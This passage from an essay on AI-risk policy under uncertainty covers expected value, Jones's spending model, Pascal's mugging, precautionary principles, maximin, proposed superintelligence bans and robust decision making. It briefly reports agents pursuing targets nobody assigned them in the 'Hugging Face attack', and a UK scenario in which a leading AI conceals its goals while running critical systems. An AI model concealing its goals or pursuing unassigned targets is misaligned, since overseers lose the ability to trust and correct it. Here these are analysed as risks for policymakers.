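The first two are equal when *c* is about 1.2%, and the last two when it is about 57%. These are the thresholds from the earlier example. Hubinger's 10% and Irving's 50% both fall between them, where safeguards do best, so the minister does not have to decide which is more accurate. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the same point about nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Their estimates do not have to be exact, because it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value.

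Near the lower threshold, wrongly allowing unrestricted development can lose more expected value than wrongly requiring safeguards. A minister who requires safeguards loses 0.74 points of expected value if the chance of catastrophe is really zero, while one who allows unrestricted development loses about 5.5 if the chance is really 10%. Suppose two equally credible advisers put the chance at 0.1% and 10%. The average is about 5%, so the minister should require safeguards even though one of the advisers would not.

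The threshold also depends on the chance of recoverable damage, which is easier to estimate. If that chance were above about 14% instead of 9%, safeguards would have the higher expected value even with no chance of catastrophe. Officials can learn about recoverable damage from events like the Hugging Face attack, so they may be able to justify safeguards without settling the argument about extinction.

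The method used to average uncertain estimates can greatly change the result. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI risk, Bates surveyed 42 people about six steps that would all have to happen for out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Bates objected that this leaves out how much people disagree about each step. One very low number is enough to make the whole product low, so when he modelled the spread of answers, his best estimate was 1.6%, with a better-than-even chance that the risk was below 3%. But expected value depends on the average risk across all the possibilities, including the few in which it is very high. If the uncertainties about the six steps are independent, that average is still about 19%. Bates's result is a good reason to find out whether we live in a low-risk world. Until somebody does, a minister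 maximising expected value should use the higher figure.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) turns a probability into a budget. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones reasons that if the danger will arrive within 10 to 20 years, spending 5% to 10% of income each year might be appropriate, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

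His model adds assumptions about how well the money works. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Half of that risk is beyond anyone's power to remove. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest, and each further year's GDP would eliminate half of what was left. Future generations count for nothing. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

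| Assumption changed | Best annual spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---:|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Counting one future generation raises the figure most, and assuming that only a fifth of the risk can be removed lowers it most. Jones's model multiplies the initial risk by the share of it that money can remove, so halving either has the same effect. A government that argues only about p(doom) is neglecting the equally important question of how much of the risk money can remove. In 10 million simulations that Jones ran with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the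 risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

These spending figures look much too high, even if the assumptions are right. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to measure the value of a life in years of consumption but the spending in ten-year periods, which makes the spending look about ten times as worthwhile as it is.

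A simpler calculation avoids this problem. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. Under Jones's baseline assumptions about effectiveness, it would lower a 1% risk by only about 0.03 points, which is not enough. It would be worthwhile if the initial risk were about 2.5% or more, or if the spending were about two and a half times as effective. Hinton's 10% would easily justify the spending, but nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk.

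In January 2026 Jones was still recommending that the United States spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That could be true even if the model's estimate is too high, because the first few billion dollars may achieve much more per dollar than hundreds of billions would on average.

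Jones's baseline leaves out future generations, and Shulman and Thornley think governments should also leave them out when arguing for prevention. Using published estimates, they calculate that Americans have on average about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident. They think this justifies far more spending on prevention than governments now do. Counting everyone who might ever live would justify even more, but they warn that it would also lead governments to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, which most voters would not accept.

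### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

The danger that Shulman and Thornley want to avoid is an old problem for expected value. Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician, argued that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite, so any chance of it outweighs a finite sacrifice. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) gets a similar result without infinity. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger can and will repay him at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected value of the offer is 100 days, which is more than the wallet is worth to Pascal, so he hands it over.

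A minister could lose an argument in the same way. If someone lowered the table's score for a catastrophe under unrestricted development by about 740 trillion points, even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of that catastrophe would make safeguards better than unrestricted development. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour makes the argument harder to dismiss by replacing the magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an ordinary action could affect it.

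The alternatives to using expected value in such cases also have problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability about 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any more life, and dies that night.

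Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value tiny chances of enormous payoffs has at least one of three faults. A reckless theory implies that any certain good is worth giving up for a minute chance of something vast enough. A timid theory permits refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under a theory that is neither, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

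In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) accepts the reckless answer, which he calls fanaticism. He argues that people who reject it must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. He also doubts that intuition is a good guide to small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million. Eric Schwitzgebel disagrees in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He thinks people can stop using formal decision theory when enormous values lead it to absurd results, since they managed without it for most of history.

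Governments can avoid much of this dispute by counting only people who are alive today. If they value each life at $10 million, the loss of all 8 billion is worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing it is worth only $80, so a Pascal's mugger could get little money from them. The limit is partly a political choice, since it leaves out everyone who might live later, and it makes the government timid in Beckstead and Thomas's terms. The warnings about AI remain serious even with this limit. A 1% chance of losing $80 quadrillion has an expected cost of $800 trillion, and Hubinger's estimate of the risk is 10%. People who compare him with Pascal's mugger need to explain why the probability is tiny, because insurers and surgeons deal with 10% risks every day.

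### When the expected loss has no limit

Even a government that ignores far-fetched threats may find that the worst outcomes dominate its calculations. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this happens when people have to learn about a danger from limited experience. Suppose some quantity follows a bell curve with a known average and standard deviation. The chance of a result at least five standard deviations above average is about one in 3.5 million. If people have to estimate the average and standard deviation from only five observations, the chance of a result that far above average, by their estimates, is about one in 200. Extreme results become much more likely because the true variation may be greater than the observations suggest. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

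Weitzman combined fat tails with the common economic assumption that losses hurt more the poorer people become. He showed that the expected loss from a catastrophe can then be infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. No budget would be large enough, and the usual comparison of costs and benefits would no longer work. He applied this to global warming, using 22 studies and some rough adjustments to estimate a chance of about 5% that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C, and about 1% that it would warm by more than 20°C. He called these figures unbelievably crude, but thought that economists who left such possibilities out should have to explain why.

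Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem requires special assumptions. In his simplified version, *k* describes how quickly the probability falls as consumption approaches zero, with a lower *k* meaning a fatter tail, and α describes how strongly people dislike risk. The expected loss is infinite only if α is at least *k* + 2, so a fat tail is not enough by itself. For example, the loss is finite when *k* is 1.5 and α is 2.5, but infinite when *k* is 1 and α is 3.5. Nordhaus found that the distribution of past collapses in consumption did not have a fat enough tail to produce an infinite expected loss.

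He also thought the assumption of infinite loss was unrealistic. A society that regarded zero consumption as infinitely bad would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept some tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He added that a terrible outcome need not affect a decision if no available policy can prevent it.

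Weitzman had already proposed a limit to make the loss finite, similar to the value of a life but for the survival of civilisation. The answer then depends on that limit, which he expected to be very high. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. For extinction from AI, Nordhaus's objection to infinite losses is persuasive, because a government can put a finite value on the lives at stake. His evidence from past economic disasters is less helpful, since all of them had survivors and none involved a technology more capable than people. Ministers should therefore keep the worst cases in the calculation, but should not base their decision on someone's choice to score those cases as infinitely bad.

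### Ranges instead of single numbers

Savage's theory requires one probability for each outcome, and many people do not think that way. In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win a prize for drawing red than for drawing black, which suggests they think the probability of black is below one third. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think it is above one third. No single probability fits both choices, and people seem to prefer odds they know.

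Savage's followers would call this a mistake. Another response is to let people hold a range of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Someone might buy a £100 bet on black for up to £20 but sell it only for £50 or more. De Finetti's definition does not allow this gap, because it assumes everyone has exactly one fair price. Leike's range of 10% to 90% for p(doom) is an imprecise probability.

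Ranges can still rule out some policies. If the minister thinks the chance of catastrophe is between 0.5% and 10%, safeguards have a higher expected value than a halt throughout the range, so the minister can drop the halt. But unrestricted development does best at the bottom of the range and safeguards do best at the top, so the minister needs another rule to choose between them. A common rule is to choose the policy whose lowest expected value in the range is highest. That value is −2.8 for unrestricted development and 2.66 for safeguards, so the minister requires safeguards. But this rule makes the choice depend on the most pessimistic estimate in the range. If the minister widened the range to include anything above 57%, the same rule would recommend a halt, no matter how many advisers thought the risk was close to zero.

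## The case for guarding against the worst outcome

Some people think the most pessimistic estimate should decide policy when nobody could recover from the danger, even though this rule looks excessive to anyone who wants the best results on average. If a government restricts a technology that turns out to be harmless, it loses some benefits but can lift the restriction later, whereas extinction is permanent.

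### From the Rio Declaration to the burden of proof

This view draws on the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the idea grew partly out of cases such as asbestos, where officials disregarded early warnings because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time scientists had the proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

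The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments should not postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage just because the science is not fully certain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of stronger versions, called weak versions like this one sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002).

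The Rio version demands little, however. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that people who take no precautions still comply with it, as long as they do not give scientific uncertainty as their reason. A minister could comply while refusing to regulate AI because of the cost, or because China might get ahead. The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks the Rio version would still make a difference if officials took it seriously, because they could not rely on methods that need probabilities to give an answer, such as ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

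A stronger version came out of a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed that people proposing a risky activity should bear the burden of proof. Under this rule an AI company would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, whereas normally a government has to show that a product is dangerous before banning it. Supporters usually mean proof to an agreed standard, not absolute certainty. The rule also gives companies a reason to study the dangers of their products, which they may avoid doing if they can keep selling a product until somebody proves it harmful.

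*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) sets a much higher standard. Under it, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to health or the environment unless it is almost certainly safe. If MIRI is right that tests on weaker systems reveal little about stronger ones, no company could meet that standard for superintelligence, and the rule would for now amount to a ban.

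### Repeated risks of ruin

Taleb and colleagues base this demand on the mathematics of ruin, meaning total, irreversible failure. A gambler can recover from losing half their money but not from losing all of it, because they have nothing left to bet. If humanity runs a 1% risk of ruin every year, its chance of surviving two years is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

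The same reasoning applies to a regulator who judges each new AI model separately. If every model had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, each approval might look reasonable, but after a hundred models the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%.

However, the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same and that people keep taking it. Most of the danger from AI may instead come in the few years around the first superintelligence. A 1% risk that humanity takes once leaves a 99% chance of survival, so the argument from ruin adds little to the case against taking it. Safety methods may also improve from one model to the next.

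Taleb and colleagues used the argument against genetically modified crops but treated the harm from nuclear energy as more limited and better understood. Other writers had applied worst-case reasoning to nuclear power. Sunstein (2024) says in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that both examples now look badly out of date, and he takes this as a reason to be careful when applying such arguments to particular technologies.

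### When maximin makes sense

Maximin gives precaution a definite rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated its appeal in 2006 with two options. In the first, you either get $100 or get shot, and in the second, you either get $50 or get a slap on the wrist. You should probably take the second if you have no idea of the odds, but you might prefer the first if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million.

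Gardiner did not recommend maximin for every decision. He adapted conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and argued that the rule is reasonable when all of these hold:

1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
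4. The threats are realistic.

He thought climate change met these conditions, because the cost of cutting emissions was large but manageable. Sunstein objects that people care a great deal about the higher energy prices, unemployment and poverty that maximin could bring. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) uses examples from navigation to argue, more broadly, that no single rule captures all the sensible ways of being careful.

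For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. People who think AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone usually think it could also cure diseases and make the world much richer. Supporters of a halt can answer that it would only postpone these gains until AI was safe. That is a fair answer for humanity as a whole, but not for people who die in the meantime of diseases that AI would have cured.

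The guaranteed minimum also has to be acceptable. In the minister's table, maximin leads to a halt, which could still end in a catastrophe scored at −35. The minister would give up the benefits of AI without being sure of avoiding catastrophe.

Sunstein has developed a version for catastrophes that avoids some of these problems. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), he argued for precautions against worst cases partly because people can underestimate the expected harm from catastrophes. He added that politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits come much later. In his 2024 essay, he recommended asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by guarding against it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly, even if they cannot assign probabilities.

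In the minister's table, moving from unrestricted development to safeguards raises the worst score by 60 points and lowers the score by 2 points if the technology is harmless. Moving from safeguards to a halt raises the worst score by only 5 more points and lowers the score by another 8 if the technology is harmless. With these scores, Sunstein's questions strongly support safeguards but give little support to a halt.

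### How unlikely a disaster must be before people can ignore it

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors follow this rule when they examine many patients who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a real one could be fatal. Courts, by contrast, require strong evidence to convict, because punishing an innocent person is a serious mistake.

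Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals on the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that the seals could fail in freezing weather. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected. NASA's management was aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

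For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. If an adviser put the chance of extinction at only 0.1%, that estimate would still be 10,000 times the limit. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who dismiss the danger. In 2023, the editors of the journal *Nature* called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. Price criticises them for lacking the expertise to justify that much confidence.

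The acceptable probability should not fall in strict proportion to the number of deaths. If 1 in 100,000 were acceptable for a crew of seven, the limit for eight billion people would be roughly 1 in 100 trillion. Nobody could show that any AI policy, even a halt, was that safe, and officials would be as easy to exploit as Pascal in the story of the mugger.

Price's rule is more convincing as a test of which dangers deserve attention than as a guide to policy. NASA could have made *Challenger* safer simply by waiting for warmer weather. Policymakers could likewise start with modest measures against AI risk, such as examining companies' safety plans, but they would need a stronger argument for a long halt to AI development.

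### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Some people think the argument is already strong enough to justify banning superintelligent AI. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should ban it now and not wait for another warning shot. On the day his article appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States.

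As Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it and seek an international agreement, but the government refused to back the bill.

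Any such law has to define what it bans. The American bill covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A calculator exceeds human ability at arithmetic, so a workable law would have to specify which abilities count. The part about destroying humanity is closer to the real concern, but no regulator could safely run a full test for that capability.

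*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at MIRI, avoids this problem by proposing limits on the computing power used to train AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, and could do smaller runs freely. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations.

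People could keep using existing AI models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The agreement would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that a limit on computing power would not last without such a ban. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, developers could build models as capable as those trained at the upper limit today, using training runs too small to need approval.

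To check compliance, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips. They could use sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Owners would have to keep any large group of chips in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. The limit for unmonitored groups would be the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would also interview the researchers with the skills to make AI more powerful, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

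Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions at first, and the coalition could go further to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence between countries.

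Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so their case does not rely on maximin alone. At a 10% risk, the scores in the minister's table favour safeguards over a halt. But they think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so they would reject the score of −40 for safeguards in a catastrophe. If safeguards made no difference and scored −100, like unrestricted development, the halt would have the highest expected value once the risk exceeded about 11%. Their disagreement with people who prefer safeguards is therefore largely about whether safeguards work, which researchers can investigate without settling the probability of extinction.

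### The dangers of a halt

Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precautionary principles is that they forbid both action and inaction. If officials had to prevent every possible risk to health, safety or the environment, they could not allow AI, but they could not halt it either, because a halt could create other risks, such as delaying new medicines. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) describes slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if all developers slow down but anyone who does so alone may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, Chinese companies might need only about six months' work to catch up.

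A halt could also concentrate power, because governments would monitor computing and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think it would be greater without an agreement, because one to ten people might then control a superintelligence. That reply assumes that somebody could control it. People who expect AI to escape human control have less reason to worry about a dictator using it, though they have more reason to fear the AI itself.

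Defenders of precaution answer that sensible versions apply only to severe threats, and that the harms from acting and not acting are often very unequal. Steel adds that officials should choose the cheapest precaution that the precautionary principle would not itself forbid. Under a rule that the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated in 2003, officials remove every option that could lead to an outcome below some cut-off, then choose among the rest. The result depends heavily on where they set the cut-off. A cut-off of −50 rules out only unrestricted development, one of −37 leaves only the halt, and one of −30 leaves the minister with no options, which is the paralysis that Sunstein described.

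The mathematics of ruin can also count against a permanent halt to AI development. Suppose that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, give humanity a 0.2% chance of extinction each year, and that safe AI would halve it. The chance of surviving a century would be about 82% without AI and 90% with it. On these invented figures, building AI would improve humanity's chances unless AI itself had more than about a 9.5% chance of killing everyone. But a 20-year halt would lower the chance of surviving the century by only about two percentage points, so it would be worthwhile if researchers used the time to reduce the danger from AI by more than that.

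So the charge of paralysis is a weak argument against a temporary halt that most developers would obey. It is stronger if the halt could cause a catastrophe, for instance if the coalition attacked a rival's data centres and started a nuclear war. Officials would then have to judge which catastrophe was more likely, which is the kind of estimate maximin was meant to avoid.

### Invented catastrophes

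Anyone can imagine a disaster, so a government that took precautions against every conceivable one would never finish. The philosopher Neil Manson made this objection in 2002. He pointed out that every precautionary principle specifies a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a remedy. If the harm is catastrophic and a bare possibility is enough evidence, the principle defeats itself, because the remedy might also cause a catastrophe. Pascal's wager has a similar problem, because there might be a god who punishes people for believing only out of fear of hell. Someone could likewise argue that halting AI would leave humanity defenceless against a disaster that only AI could prevent.

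The usual reply is to require a plausible threat, as Gardiner does, but officials must then decide how much evidence makes a threat plausible. Turner and Hartzell warn that if officials require too much, the principle will no longer apply to the uncertain dangers it was meant for. Sunstein adds that officials who dismiss a threat as unrealistic have already judged its probability to be very low. A plausibility test therefore still requires a judgement about probability, though a much rougher one than choosing between 1% and 10%.

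The bioethicist David Resnik suggests asking whether there are scientific arguments for a threat, such as a precedent, a close analogy or a coherent explanation of how it would happen. Loss of control over AI passes this test. MIRI has set out the steps by which it could happen, and the Hugging Face attack showed that agents can go after targets nobody gave them, although no AI has yet come close to overpowering humanity. A warning that chatbots will attract hostile aliens would fail the test, because nobody can explain how that would happen or point to anything similar.

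Passing the test does not justify every remedy. The economist Alan Randall proposes that the strength of the remedy should depend on both the evidence and the seriousness of the threat. He would also accept weaker evidence for a remedy likely to produce more evidence. On that basis, a government would need stronger evidence to impose a halt lasting decades than to require companies to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

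### Giving the worst case extra weight

Economists have long objected that maximin ignores everything except the worst case. Suppose one policy can score 15 or −6 and another can score 10 or −5. Maximin picks the second because its worst score is one point higher, even if the first is far more likely to turn out well. Some critics say only someone infinitely averse to risk would choose this way. Sunstein replies that this criticism assumes people know the probabilities, but maximin is meant for cases where they do not. He concedes that such cases are rare, because officials can often at least give a range of probabilities.

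He also describes a more practical problem with maximin. A society might face a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other very bad dangers, some of them 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on preventing the first catastrophe and have nothing left for harm that was almost certain to happen.

Gardiner's conditions rule out many of these cases, since they allow maximin only when people have little to lose by following it. Another reply is to give the worst case more weight without ignoring the other outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for doing this. People may dislike not knowing the odds, or they may think worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the odds are known. The paper favours the second reason, which would still support caution if forecasters agreed on a p(doom).

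The minister could, for example, double the weight of catastrophe and recoverable damage, treating their probabilities as 2% and 18% instead of 1% and 9%. Safeguards would then overtake unrestricted development, 5.96 to 4.2, and the halt would still come last at −0.7.

A minister who has no probabilities can take a weighted average of each policy's best and worst scores. Maximin is the extreme case, in which the worst score gets all the weight. Safeguards score highest whenever the worst score gets between about 3% and 62% of the weight, so ministers who differ widely in caution could still agree on them.

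## The case for policies that hold up across many futures

People who disagree about the odds of a disaster, or about how much the worst case should count, may still agree on a policy. Many analysts who study deep uncertainty therefore start by testing each policy in a wide range of possible futures, finding the conditions in which it fails and trying to improve it. They ask about probabilities only afterward, if the choice still depends on them.

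### Robust decision making

The best-known method of this kind is robust decision making, which grew out of an argument at RAND in the 1980s about computer simulations of war. In April 1982, Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a task force to retake them. The ships needed weeks to get there and everyone knew which forces would fight, so sceptics challenged supporters of combat models to predict the outcome. The supporters declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

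One answer is that a commander who does not trust a model to predict a war can still use it to find out what would make a plan fail. Robust decision making applies this idea in five steps:

1. The people involved in the decision list the possible policies, what they want to achieve and what they cannot predict.
2. Analysts put together hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions, and use a computer model to work out how every policy would do in each one.
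3. They search the results for the conditions in which a policy fails. A plan may survive high demand or a drought, for example, but not both together.
4. They amend the policies to deal with those failures, then test them again.
5. They choose signs to watch for and decide in advance what to do if one appears.

A robust policy does well, compared with the alternatives, in a wide range of futures. Analysts can measure this by setting a limit on regret and counting the futures in which each policy stays within it. With a limit of 5 points in the minister's table, unrestricted development passes only if the technology is harmless, the halt passes only if it is not, and safeguards pass in all three futures. Minimax regret also selects safeguards here, but the two rules can lead to different choices because minimax regret depends only on each policy's largest shortfall.

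Lempert thinks these methods could repair communication between experts, decision-makers and the public. People who distrust each other's forecasts do not have to agree on one model before they start, because analysts can use several and everyone can help design the policy. In the AI debate, someone with a p(doom) of 1% and someone with a p(doom) of 50% could both ask how a licensing scheme would fail.

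### Planning for the Colorado River

Water planners have used robust decision making on the Colorado River. The river supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland, according to the *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), an environmental review by the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet a year among seven American states, and a 1944 treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot would cover an acre of land to a depth of one foot.) Planners used to estimate future supply from past flows, which have become a poor guide as the climate warms.

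In 2010 the states and the Bureau began a study of the next 50 years, and RAND helped them use robust decision making. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, above an elevation of 1,000 feet. They combined nearly 2,000 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures.

Existing policy failed in many of these futures. The analysts looked for a pattern in the failures and found that the lower states were in danger if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the river also went through an eight-year drought with average flows below 13 million. Such conditions had occurred before, so people could take the danger seriously without believing a climate forecast.

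The planners then put together four packages of measures, which included conservation, recycling waste water and desalination. In the simulations, managers introduced the measures in stages. Each year they checked the water levels in the two main reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, and the river's flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set thresholds, they started the next measure on the list. Strategies like this had more balanced results than fixed plans. Carrying on as before did badly in dry futures, while taking every measure at the start wasted money in wet ones.

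No package worked in every future. In futures with a declining supply, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. Bloom, who extended the study in 2015, found that if the chance of a severe decline reached about 30%, even these measures would probably not be enough, and the states would need larger changes such as water markets and new technologies.

The Bureau of Reclamation used similar methods in 2026 to prepare new rules for the river. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) compares the options by the range of conditions in which each one meets its goals and by the flows in which it is likely to fail. The analysis did not end the political dispute. Cohen (2026) reports in *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan* that the final review followed years of stalled negotiations. In July, Snider (2026) wrote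 in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with 'draconian' cuts for Arizona* that the plan might still lead to a legal battle. In August, after both reservoirs had hit record lows, the Interior Department (2026) issued guidelines for only 2027 and 2028, within a ten-year framework.

The states were arguing about who should go without water, and no number of simulated futures could settle that. Similarly, an analysis of AI policy might persuade both the American and Chinese governments that slowing down would work in most futures, but they could still disagree about who should slow down first.

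### Britain's scenarios for AI in 2030

The Bureau had a detailed model of the river, its dams and its users. No comparable model exists for AI, so officials have to rely more on experts to describe possible futures. The fullest official attempt is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK Government Office for Science wrote to help government departments test their plans. The office made its first set of scenarios in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025, and replaced it in June 2026.

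AI had changed a great deal in the meantime. The Government Office for Science cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that leading models could complete on their own about half the time. The length of these tasks rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

The scenarios are built around six uncertainties:

- how capable AI becomes
- who develops the best models and who can use them
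- whether AI stays under control and how much harm malicious users do
- how widely people and organisations adopt it
- how many workers it replaces
- how far countries cooperate

The team combined these into five scenarios:

| Scenario | AI's ability by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Organisations give AI little autonomy, economic gains are small and defences contain most of the harm |
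| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Many companies and countries have powerful models, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, allies share safety standards and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | AI replaces many office workers, and much of the profit leaves Britain |
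| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries race for an advantage, and the leading AI system conceals its goals while running critical systems |

In 2023 the team gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the team separated job losses from adoption, which made six uncertainties, and rewrote all the scenarios. They added the Augmented Growth scenario partly to better balance risks and opportunities.

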